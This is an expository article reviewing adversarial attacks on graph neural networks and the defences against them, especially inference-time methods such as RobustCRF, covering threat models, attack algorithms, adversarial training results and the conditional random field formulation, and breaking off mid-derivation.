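# Inference-time defences for graph neural networks against adversarial perturbations

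## How is a graph neural network attacked, and where can a defence act?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the connections between them, such as papers that cite one another, people who follow one another, or atoms that share a bond. Its most common benchmark task is node classification, which means assigning each item, or node, to a class. Anyone who can alter a few connections or node attributes can change some of the model's predictions. Researchers have published dozens of defences since about 2018, most of which change the model's training or architecture. A smaller group, usually called inference-time or post-hoc defences, leaves the trained model unchanged and acts when it predicts, by smoothing its outputs or repairing the graph it receives.

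### From a graph to a prediction

A GNN takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ describes one node. Nearly every experiment in this field uses Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers. In Cora, a link is a citation, a row of $X$ records which of 1,433 words occur in the paper, and the classes are seven research topics.

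The model works by message passing. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, pools them with an operation that ignores their order, and merges the result with its own vector. After two layers a node's vector carries information from nodes two links away. The standard simple version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined by the layer

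$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors after $l$ layers, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ links each node to itself, so that its own vector is included. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree (its number of links, including the self-link). Multiplying by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides weights what node $u$ passes to node $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, which limits the influence of nodes with many links. $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The usual model stacks two layers and ends with a softmax, which turns each node's final vector into class probabilities. Training needs few labels; Kipf and Welling used 20 per class, or 140 in total on Cora.

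A graph neural network gets much of its accuracy from the links between nodes. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignores links reaches 55.9% accuracy, while a two-layer GCN reaches 79.8%. An attacker can target this 24-point gain by altering the links.

In a simplified example, a node's score is the average of its own value, 0.8, and those of its three neighbours, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The score is 0.75, and any score of at least 0.5 puts the node in the right class. An attacker adds false links to two nodes with the value 0.1, and the score drops to 0.533, which still gives the right class. A false link to a third such node lowers the score to 0.471, and the node changes class.

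The four original values exceed the threshold by 1.0 in total and each false link takes away 0.4, so the attacker needs three false links. A node with thirty neighbours and the same average would take twenty. Nodes with few links are therefore easier to attack, and they are common. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that most nodes of the citation graph Cora-ML have fewer than three links. The attacker could also lower the neighbours' values by altering their features, without changing any links. In a two-layer model, changing a neighbour's links also affects the node indirectly.

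### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack comes after training, when the model predicts. The weights $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the altered graph $\tilde{A}$ that makes the predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\big)$$

where $y$ holds the true labels, $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures the error, and $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's reach. A poisoning attack comes before training, so the weights themselves depend on $\tilde{A}$. Evasion is the easier of the two for the attacker, as Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, point out, because the target stands still. It is also the natural test for an inference-time defence, which has no direct remedy for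 bad weights that a model has already learned from a poisoned graph.

The attack budget $\Delta$ limits the number of links that the attacker may add or remove. Formally, $\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$: the number of changed matrix entries is at most $2\Delta$, since an undirected link fills two entries. Papers usually give the budget as a percentage, and the percentages do not all have the same base. Gosch and colleagues warn that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, when the average node there has 5.68 links. But the graph has 7,981 links by the count of Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, so 798 is a tenth of them. The 5% seems to come out right only if each link counts twice. (The warning survives the correction: 399 changes would still rewire a typical neighbourhood seventy times over.)

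In their experiments, Gosch and colleagues, and later Lee and Park, set the budget as a fraction $\epsilon$ of half the sum of the attacked nodes' degrees. With a tenth of Cora's nodes under attack, $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives a budget of about 53 links, whereas ten per cent of all the links in Cora would be about 528.

An attack can also be local, targeting one node, or global, using one shared budget to lower accuracy across many nodes.

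Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the classifier's weights and the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees neither the weights nor the gradients, and has to query the model or practise on a substitute. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes against one model and applies them to another. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of both the classifier and the defence. White-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an attacker can know every weight of a classifier and nothing about the filter in front of it.

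Suppose the defender of the node in the example deletes every link between nodes whose values differ by more than 0.5. The three links to nodes at 0.1 are removed and the score returns to 0.75. An attacker who knows the rule links to nodes at 0.35 instead. Those links stay, and seven of them bring the score down to 0.495. The defence helps, because the attacker now needs seven links instead of three, but it would have looked unbreakable if tested only against the original three.

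The choice of attack matters a great deal when interpreting results. As Mujkanovic and colleagues put it, an attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far can be higher than accuracy under the worst possible attack, but not lower. They still see a place for non-adaptive attacks, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything.

Evaluating defences in the transductive setting can also distort the results. In this setting, the test nodes are present during training, with their features and links but without their labels. In the inductive setting, they arrive after training. Kipf and Welling used the transductive setting, and Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were built for it. Gosch and colleagues proved that a defender in this setting can trivially defeat evasion by storing the clean graph during training and substituting it for whatever graph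 comes in at prediction. This gives perfect robustness without reducing accuracy. It also does not change the classifier, so it formally counts as an inference-time defence. It would top any transductive ranking, even though it is useless once a new node appears.

### The attacks

Random feature noise is the mildest attack. The attacker adds a random draw from a normal distribution to every feature, without using the model or targeting any particular node. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024), which presents the inference-time method RobustCRF, scales the noise by 0.5.

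DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") removes random links between nodes of the same class and adds random links between nodes of different classes. It needs labels, or guesses at them, but no gradients. Abbahaddou and colleagues ran it as a black-box attack with a substitute model, allowing it to change up to 10% of the links.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a proper optimisation method. An attacker must choose which links to flip (add if absent, remove if present), and even three flips at a single Cora node allow about 3.3 billion combinations. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), Kaidi Xu and colleagues used PGD to avoid enumerating these.

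1. Replace the yes-or-no choice for each possible link by a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and move all the numbers in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: shift and clip the numbers so that their sum stays within $\Delta$. Repeat from step 2.
4. Draw several concrete graphs from the final probabilities and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

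According to *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), gradient-based solvers of this kind do much better than the older greedy method. PGD can also perturb features, and Abbahaddou and colleagues use it this way in a white-box attack with a perturbation rate of 15%. Their paper expands PGD as "Proximal Gradient Descent" but cites Xu's work. The PGD results for RobustCRF therefore concern attacks on features, while elsewhere in the literature PGD usually refers to attacks on links.

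PGD on links needs a number for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this takes around 20 GB of memory for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. The paper's attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), keeps only a random block of pairs in memory. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others, at least half of the block, with new random ones. Later it stops resampling and fine-tunes the remaining pairs. Geisler and colleagues used PRBCD to run global attacks on a graph of 2.5 million nodes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the same principle to poisoning.

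Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss that the attacker maximises. The ordinary training loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more wrong, so a global attack that uses it wastes budget on nodes that are already misclassified. They replaced it with $\tanh(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*})$, where $z_{c^*}$ is the model's raw score for the true class and the other term is its highest score for any other class. This loss flattens out once a node is misclassified by a wide margin, and they report that better losses can double an attack's strength. Two attacks called PRBCD may therefore differ a good deal if they use different losses.

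PRBCD requires a model with usable gradients with respect to link weights, according to the documentation in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*. A defence that cuts links by a hard rule interrupts those gradients, so an attacker has to find a smooth approximation of the rule before running PRBCD against it.

LRBCD, the locally constrained variant from Gosch and colleagues, limits the number of flips at each node as well as the total. In most of their experiments, the limit for each node is half its degree, rounded down. The algorithm considers candidate flips from most to least promising and accepts each one only if the global budget and the budgets of both end nodes allow it. The node in the example has three links, so LRBCD could make only one flip there. Adding one false link leaves the node's score at 0.62, and its prediction does not change.

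These attacks differ in how much they reduce accuracy. In the inductive tests of Gosch and colleagues on Cora, an undefended GCN had a clean accuracy (the share of test nodes it classifies correctly on the unaltered graph) of 79.9%. Its attacked accuracy, the same share on the altered graph, was 59.1% under PRBCD at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 60.8% under LRBCD. Using a different split of the same graph, Abbahaddou and colleagues found that DICE reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 81.9%, even though DICE could change roughly 500 links and PRBCD only about 50. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but the split is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, so DICE is a weak test of a defence.

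### The benchmark graphs

Eight graphs supply most of the evidence. Several circulate in more than one version, so the table gives the sizes from two papers.

| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Nodes / links in Abbahaddou and colleagues | Nodes / links in Lee and Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers | 7 | 2,708 / 5,208 | 2,708 / 5,278 |
| CoraML | papers | 7 | 2,995 / 8,226 | 2,810 / 7,981 |
| CiteSeer | papers | 6 | 3,327 / 4,552 | 2,110 / 3,668 |
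| PubMed | papers | 3 | 19,717 / 44,338 | 19,717 / 44,324 |
| PolBlogs | political blogs | 2 | 1,490 / 19,025 | not used |
| CS | authors | 15 | 18,333 / 81,894 | not used |
| Texas | web pages | 5 | 183 / 309 | not used |
| OGB-arXiv | papers | 40 | 31,971 / 71,669 | 169,343 / 1,157,799 |

The RobustCRF paper lists OGB-arXiv (last row) with fewer than a fifth of the nodes and about 6% of the links of the full graph. Its one test on what it calls a large dataset therefore used a graph closer in size to PubMed. The two papers also list different sizes for CiteSeer, though the gap is smaller, so their accuracies on it are not directly comparable.

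In the citation graphs, linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. Lee and Park give a rate of 0.80 for Cora and PubMed, 0.73 for CiteSeer and 0.65 for OGB-arXiv. Many defences rely on homophily and treat a link between two dissimilar papers as suspicious. Texas lacks this property, and it is so small that a few test nodes can change accuracy by a percentage point or more. PolBlogs has no node features, so defences that compare them cannot work there.

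### Input, model, output

A prediction is $f_\theta(A, X)$, and a defender can intervene at the input $(A, X)$, the model $f_\theta$, or the output. The node with three false links and a score of 0.471 can illustrate each case.

A defender can act at the input by repairing the graph before the network processes it. The rule about differences above 0.5 is one such repair. Jaccard-GCN, one of the oldest defences, applies a similar rule to real graphs by deleting links between nodes whose features overlap too little.

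A defender who works on the model might replace the average with the median. The seven values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a median of 0.6, so the node keeps its class, though a fourth false link would lower the median to 0.35. The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues is a smooth version of the median. Model defences also include changes to how the model learns, above all adversarial training, which trains it on attacked graphs.

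A defence that acts on the output runs the unchanged classifier on many altered copies of the input graph and combines its answers, without having to decide which copy is the true graph. For example, the defender could delete each of the node's six links with probability one half. Of the 64 equally likely results, 38 give a score of at least 0.5, so a majority vote restores the right class. The result is marginal, since six of those 38 score exactly 0.5. Randomised smoothing is this kind of vote, and RobustCRF also uses altered copies but combines the answers in a more elaborate way.

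Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences under three main headings (graph, training and architecture), with none for the output.

"Post-hoc" can mean that a defence leaves the trained classifier's weights unchanged, or that it needs no training of its own. RobustCRF has both properties. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe it as working "without requiring any training", although they chose its settings separately for each graph. A Jaccard filter in front of a finished model also has both, and needs only a threshold. Lee and Park's GPR-GAE has only the first. It attaches to an existing classifier, but it is itself a neural network, which they train for 2,000 rounds to restore graphs that they have randomly damaged. GOOD-AT, an earlier method that Lee and Park compare with theirs, trains 20 small detector networks on the results of attacks against a GCN.

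Someone who has downloaded a model but has no access to its training data can use a Jaccard filter or RobustCRF with it straight away, but GPR-GAE must first be trained on a clean graph of the same kind.

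## Why have most defences worked on training?

Someone with a downloaded model and no training data can use few of the published defences, because most of them have to be in place while the model learns. Abbahaddou and colleagues give this as a reason for developing RobustCRF, but without a count. The survey by Mujkanovic and colleagues makes one possible, since it assigns each of its 49 defences to a single category. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

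| What the defence changes | Defences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | 20 | adversarial training |
| Architecture | 18 | GNNGuard |
| Graph, learned together with the classifier | 4 | ProGNN |
| Graph, cleaned in a separate step | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |

Of the 49 defences, 38 (78%) change training or architecture. ProGNN and three similar methods adjust the graph's links and the classifier's weights in the same training run, so they belong in this group too, bringing the total to 42 (86%).

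The last seven are harder to classify. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes, and SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation. Either filter can run before training, before prediction, or both. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the original Jaccard paper tested only evasion and the original SVD paper only poisoning, which would put Jaccard at inference time and SVD in training. Later papers classify the two filters in different ways. The RobustCRF abstract lists pre-processing among the methods that concentrate on the training phase, while Lee and Park class both filters as purification, which they describe as separate from the classifier. The share of defences that work on training is 86% if none of the seven filters is counted as a training defence, 90% if Jaccard and SVD are, and 100% if all seven are, so it is a majority in every case.

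The survey's selection also favours training. It covers papers that propose a robust GNN, so it leaves out wrappers that work with any existing classifier, such as randomised smoothing. It also stops in 2022, before RobustCRF and GPR-GAE appeared. However, four of the 18 architectures draw random samples when they predict as well as when they train, so they are not purely training-time defences.

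### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error on the clean graph. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst graph within the attacker's reach:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{A}\in\Phi(A)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current weights, and the outer minimisation chooses weights that survive it. Solving this exactly is out of reach in practice, so the two sides take turns. Gosch and colleagues do it like this:

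1. Train on the clean graph for ten rounds.
2. Attack the current model with 20 steps of PRBCD or LRBCD.
3. Update the weights once, using the attacked graph.
4. Attack the validation nodes in the same way and record the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 3,000 rounds, and stop early if the validation loss has not improved for 200.

A single weight update thus costs about 40 attack steps, half of them for the validation check.

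Lee and Park argue that this procedure asks one set of weights to do two conflicting jobs. They split the nodes into those with an altered link within the model's reach (two hops, for a two-layer GCN) and those without, and write the training loss as

$$\lambda\cdot\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unaffected}}\big[\ell(f(G,v),y_v)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}\;+\;(1-\lambda)\cdot\max_{G'}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{affected}}\big[\ell(f(G',v),y_v)\big]}_{\text{robustness}}$$

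where $\lambda$ is the share of unaffected nodes. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$. With a large enough budget, the attack rewires some neighbourhoods so heavily that they no longer say anything about the node's class, and the model learns from nonsense. Lee and Park conclude that this is why most researchers keep the training budget low, which leaves the finished model exposed to stronger attacks. (The formula is tidier than the reality, because the attacker's choice of $G'$ also decides which nodes are affected.)

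Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 0 and 2.8 points in Gosch and colleagues' results on Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with the architecture and the rest of the training recipe held fixed. The largest loss came from training against PRBCD on Cora, where training against LRBCD reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. The trade-off is therefore small at the budgets they used and depends on which attack the model trains against. Gosch and colleagues stress that their best adversarially trained model beats a plain GCN on clean CiteSeer, 73.7% to 72.0%, but that model also has a different architecture.

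### Changing what the layers compute

RobustGCN represents each node in its hidden layers by a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every dimension, where a GCN has a single vector. Its authors' code differs slightly from their paper; Mujkanovic and colleagues follow the code. Each layer scales every dimension by

$$\alpha = e^{-\gamma V}$$

where $V$ is the variance and $\gamma$ a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a dimension with no variance keeps its full weight, a variance of 1 reduces the weight to 37%, and a variance of 2 reduces it to 14%. The hope is that an attack will show up as high variance, so that the affected values pass on less to the neighbours. The model draws its final scores at random from the last layer's distributions. During training, an extra penalty keeps the first layer's distributions close to a standard normal.

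Before each layer, GNNGuard compares the current vectors of every pair of linked nodes by cosine similarity. It removes links with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the rest so that more similar neighbours count for more. It then blends these weights with those of the previous layer so that a link's weight does not change abruptly between layers.

The node from the previous section illustrates this. It has the value 0.8, true neighbours at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, and three false ones at 0.1. The plain average is 0.471, below the threshold of 0.5. Cosine similarity isn't useful for single numbers, so the weight here is one minus the difference between the two values. The true neighbours then get weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and each false one gets 0.3. The weighted average is 0.624, so the node keeps its class.

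In the implementation that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe, the only part of this weighting that GNNGuard learns is how strongly to blend successive layers. This makes it more like a Jaccard filter than the label "architecture" suggests. Unlike the filter, though, GNNGuard sits inside every layer and compares hidden vectors, so using it requires access to the model's internals.

GCORN is a defence against altered features. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, links a GNN's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal, and GCORN imposes that property during training. A standard bound shows why it should help. Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the features of a two-layer GCN. The scores, before the softmax, then change by at most

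$$\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|_F \;\le\; \|W^{(0)}\|\cdot\|W^{(1)}\|\cdot\|\delta\|_F$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The other ingredients of a GCN, the normalised adjacency matrix and the function that sets negative numbers to zero, never increase the overall size of a change. If each weight matrix can stretch a vector threefold, the change in the scores can be nine times as large as the change in the features. A matrix with orthonormal columns has a factor of exactly 1, so the scores change by no more than the features did. This doesn't guarantee the same class, since the constraint may also shrink the gap between the true class and its nearest rival. The bound also takes the links as given, so it does not cover an attacker who alters them.

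*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou et al., 2024) introduces NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to the hidden layers. This should make the model less dependent on the exact value of any hidden vector. Randomised smoothing instead adds noise to the input of a trained model.

### Memorising the clean graph

Until 2023 the evidence for adversarial training on graphs was weaker than it looked. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers, all of which used the transductive setting, where a defender can store the clean graph and substitute it at prediction time. Gosch and colleagues proved that this substitution is also an optimal solution to the min-max problem in adversarial training.

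An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so a model's error under attack can't be lower than its clean error. A model that replaces its input with the stored graph makes the same error in both cases. If its clean error is the lowest achievable, no adversarially trained model can do better under attack. In the transductive setting, a model can therefore get a perfect score on the adversarial objective without learning anything about resisting attacks.

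The leak came through self-training, a common way of using unlabelled nodes. A first model trains on the labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others. A second model then trains on both the real labels and these predictions, called pseudo-labels. In the transductive setting, the pseudo-labels include those of the test nodes, predicted from the clean graph, and the second model can memorise them.

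Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training by training GCNs on Cora with each, both and neither, and attacking them with PGD. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped slightly, but adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, on CiteSeer, and at a lower training budget.

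They then pushed the flaw to its limit with GPRGNN, a model that can learn how much to rely on links. GPRGNN first computes a vector for each node from its features alone, then adds up versions of that vector spread over zero, one, two and up to ten hops, each with a learned coefficient $\gamma_k$:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

where $H$ holds the feature-based vectors and $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. If every coefficient except $\gamma_0$ is exactly zero, the model ignores the links entirely and no change to them can affect it.

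Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Cora with self-training and an adversary allowed to change as many links as the graph has. Its clean accuracy was 82.0%. Accuracy fell to 81.7% under a PGD attack with the same budget at prediction time, and to 80.6% under the most damaging attack they tried. The model had learned to match node features to pseudo-labels and hardly relied on the graph. A network that ignores links would normally be much less accurate on Cora (the one in the previous section reached 55.9%), but this one had been trained on pseudo-labels for its test nodes.

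In the inductive setting, the test nodes have no pseudo-labels and don't appear in a stored copy of the training graph. Gosch and colleagues repeated their experiments in this setting. The next table shows accuracy under the LRBCD attack at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with each column adding one ingredient to the previous one.

| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | with self-training | with adversarial training as well |
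|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| CiteSeer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |

The final model is 22 to 26 points more robust than a GCN, and this time memorised test nodes can't be the reason. Unlike its transductive counterpart, it loses accuracy under attack, falling from 82.4% to 70.0% on Cora. Adversarial training, added last, accounts for between a tenth and a third of the total gain, and the more flexible architecture and self-training account for the rest. On Cora, adversarial training adds 2.4 points, which is about the size of the standard error over three random splits. On a plain GCN with self-training, it adds only 1.0 to 3.6 points at the same budget. These results support a narrower claim than Gosch and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training is a state-of-the-art defence against altered links.

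The choice of training attack can also bring the memorisation problem back in a milder form. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network against an attacker limited only by a global budget, meaning a cap on the total number of changes. The model learned to ignore the links almost completely, which is reasonable because such an attacker can rewire whole neighbourhoods and make the links worthless. When they also limited the changes at each node, the model became robust and kept using the graph.

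### Reasons for the focus on training

As late as 2023, Gosch and colleagues wrote that adversarial training had not yet stood out as a defence against altered links, so success doesn't explain the focus on training very well, at least for this method. Few papers explain that focus, so most of the reasons below are inferences from what researchers attacked and what they tested.

Poisoning attacks strongly influenced early work on defences. Nettack (2018) alters links and features to change the prediction for one chosen node. Metattack (2019) computes gradients through the whole training run to find the link changes that will most damage the trained model. Abbahaddou and colleagues class both as poisoning attacks, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that papers proposing defences most often took their altered graphs from one of these two. The label fits Metattack better, since Mujkanovic and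 colleagues run Nettack as an evasion attack and then reuse its graphs for poisoning. Of the seven prominent defences they re-examined, the original papers had tested three only against poisoning, three against both kinds of attack, and only Jaccard-GCN against evasion alone. A researcher who expects a poisoned training graph has to act before or during training, since cleaning the input later does not repair the weights.

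That inference is plausible for RobustGCN, GNNGuard and the graph filters, but it can't explain adversarial training. The survey lists ten papers on robust training. Gosch and colleagues record the type of attack that six of them defended against, and in all six it was evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training may reinforce a poisoning attack. It makes the model stable around the graph it trains on, which a poisoning attack has already altered.

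The benchmarks, like the early attacks, encouraged work on defences in training. Gosch and colleagues state that robustness research adopted the transductive setting from the common datasets, and Mujkanovic and colleagues add that poisoning is of particular interest in that setting. The effect on defences can be inferred from how these benchmarks work. A transductive benchmark has one graph, which the model uses in both training and prediction. A filter applied before training therefore also cleans the graph for prediction, so its inventor has little reason to say which stage it is meant to protect. Some papers did not say, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had to infer the evaluation setting in several cases.

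Retraining also takes little compute, although no source gives this as a reason. The GCN that Gosch and colleagues tested has two layers and 64 hidden units, which gives about 92,000 weights on Cora. They ran everything except OGB-arXiv on consumer graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. Even on OGB-arXiv, one round of adversarial training against LRBCD took about ten seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take a little over eight hours. Researchers who have to train such a small model for their experiments anyway gain little from a defence that avoids retraining.

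But some training-stage defences needed a lot of compute. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed several days of graphics-card time for their experiments with ProGNN and GRAND, and they found most defences hard to run on larger graphs. According to Gosch and colleagues, the original form of adversarial training, by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, would have needed terabytes of memory on OGB-arXiv. Low compute requirements can explain why researchers were willing to retrain on Cora, but not why they stayed with methods that did not scale beyond it.

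Message passing is an obvious place to intervene, because a false link does its damage when a node pools its neighbours' vectors. The natural repair is to make the pooling more selective. The survey supports this explanation, since 15 of its 18 architectural defences reduce the weight of suspicious links or replace the average with a more robust alternative. An output-side defence can't change the pooling, because the false neighbour's contribution is already mixed with those of the true neighbours when the scores are produced.

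The last possible explanation is that graph researchers followed the example of image recognition. Lee and Park say explicitly that adversarial training came to graphs from there, and Gosch and colleagues describe it as one of the few defences for images that have lasted. This accounts well for the ten papers on robust training, about a fifth of those surveyed. The evidence suggests that the failure of many test-time defences for images did not deter graph researchers from using them. Adaptive attacks exposed those failures, and Mujkanovic and colleagues complain that graph researchers had completely ignored the lesson. Researchers who weren't running adaptive attacks are unlikely to have chosen their defences for fear of them.

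Researchers developed graph filters, and did much of the work on architecture, because of the transductive benchmarks and the early poisoning attacks. They took up adversarial training following its use on images. None of this is a reason to think defences that act at prediction time work worse.

### What pre-trained models change

Most of these reasons assume that the person defending the model also trains it. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that this is less and less true now that pre-trained models are standard in applications. Someone who receives a finished model may find retraining impossible or expensive. Adversarial training needs a clean training graph, which the recipient may not have, and GNNGuard needs access to the model's layers.

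Lee and Park (2025) developed a separate defence for a different reason. They wanted to free the classifier from the conflict between accuracy and robustness, so they designed a purifier that fits in front of different GNNs. They did not set out to address pre-training, but their design suits it if there is a clean graph to train the purifier on.

How far the argument applies depends on which part of the system is pre-trained. In one recent design, a large language model trained by someone else turns each node's text into a feature vector, and a GNN then learns to classify the nodes from these vectors and the links. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such systems, combining eight ways of producing the features with three standard GNNs. The language model is large and reusable, but the GNN is still small and, in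 these experiments, is trained from scratch on the attacked data, so every training-stage defence in this section can still be used on it.

Ma and colleagues think poisoning the language model would take too many resources and consider evasion the more practical attack on it. They therefore alter the nodes' texts to mislead the already trained language model, then train the GNN on the resulting features. This makes the altered texts an evasion attack on the language model and a poisoning attack on the GNN. A defender who can retrain only the GNN can protect the language model only by checking its inputs or correcting its outputs.

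Their results also give some reason not to overstate the danger. The systems with language-model features lost less accuracy under poisoning than a baseline with simple word-based features, and the difference was clearest when the attacker changed a lot. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language-model features carrying more information about a node's class and its place in the graph. They also checked whether the language models had seen the benchmark answers during training, and included a dataset released after many of those models. The advantage did not depend systematically on such leakage.

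RobustCRF defends GNN classifiers that have already been trained, correcting their predictions without changing their weights. Abbahaddou's thesis presents it alongside GCORN, which constrains the weights during training, so the same researcher has worked on both kinds of defence.

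## How does a conditional random field correct a trained model's predictions?

RobustCRF is based on the assumption that inputs that differ only slightly should get similar predictions, a pattern that a successful attack breaks. It runs the trained classifier on the input graph and on slightly altered copies, then moves the prediction for the input graph towards the predictions for the copies. Abbahaddou and colleagues formulate this as a conditional random field (CRF), a probability model that gives higher probability to compatible values of linked variables, given some observations.

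### A network whose nodes are graphs

One common use of CRFs is to label the pixels of an image. *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) treats each pixel's label as a variable and the image $I$ as the observation, and gives a complete labelling $x$ the probability

$$P(x \mid I) = \frac{1}{Z(I)}\exp\big(-E(x \mid I)\big)$$

The energy $E$ is a sum of penalties, called potentials. A labelling has low energy, and therefore high probability, when each label suits its pixel and similar pixels have the same label. The partition function $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all labellings add up to one.

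The researchers who first combined CRFs with GNNs kept one variable for each item in the data. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022) explains that most GNNs treat the nodes' hidden vectors and labels as independent once the features and links are known, and that a CRF can model how they depend on one another. For example, *Conditional random field enhanced graph convolutional neural networks* (Gao, Pei and Huang, 2019) introduces a CRF layer that encourages similar nodes to have similar hidden vectors. That layer sits inside the network, so it is an architectural defence rather than a post-hoc one.

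In RobustCRF, each node of the CRF is a complete input $a = [A, X]$, meaning a whole graph with all its features. On Cora, a single CRF node is one version of the entire citation network. Two inputs share a CRF link if one lies within a radius $r$ of the other, where the distance between them is

$$d^{\alpha,\beta}\big([A,X],[\tilde A,\tilde X]\big)=\min_{P}\Big\{\alpha\,\|A-P\tilde A P^{\top}\|_2+\beta\,\|X-P\tilde X\|_2\Big\}$$

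The matrix $P$ renumbers the nodes, so two copies of the same graph with their nodes listed in different orders are at distance zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight changes to links and changes to features, respectively. Abbahaddou and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ in the CRF when they expect altered links and $\alpha = 0$ when they expect altered features.

An input has an enormous number of neighbours in this CRF. For Cora, the published settings use a radius of about 100 link changes, and roughly $10^{516}$ graphs lie within that radius of any given graph. If feature changes are also counted, the number is infinite, because features can take any value.

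Abbahaddou and colleagues describe their goal as average robustness because they consider how the model behaves across a whole neighbourhood, while an attacker searches that neighbourhood for the point where the model does worst. The published method draws neighbours at random, though Abbahaddou mentions in the later thesis that one could also build the CRF from the most damaging ones.

### Two penalties

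Let $Y_a = f_\theta(a)$ be the trained classifier's output for input $a$, and $\tilde Y_a$ the corrected output. RobustCRF looks for the corrected outputs that maximise

$$P(\tilde Y \mid Y)=\frac1Z\exp\Big\{-\sum_{a}\phi_a(\tilde Y_a,Y_a)-\sum_{(a,b)}\phi_{ab}(\tilde Y_a,\tilde Y_b)\Big\}$$

with the potentials

$$\phi_a=\sigma\,\|\tilde Y_a-Y_a\|_2^2,\qquad \phi_{ab}=(1-\sigma)\,g_{ab}\,\|\tilde Y_a-\tilde Y_b\|_2^2$$

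The second sum runs over pairs of linked inputs and counts each pair once. (This is the thesis's version. The paper's notation leaves the counting unclear, but its later steps work only if each pair counts once.)

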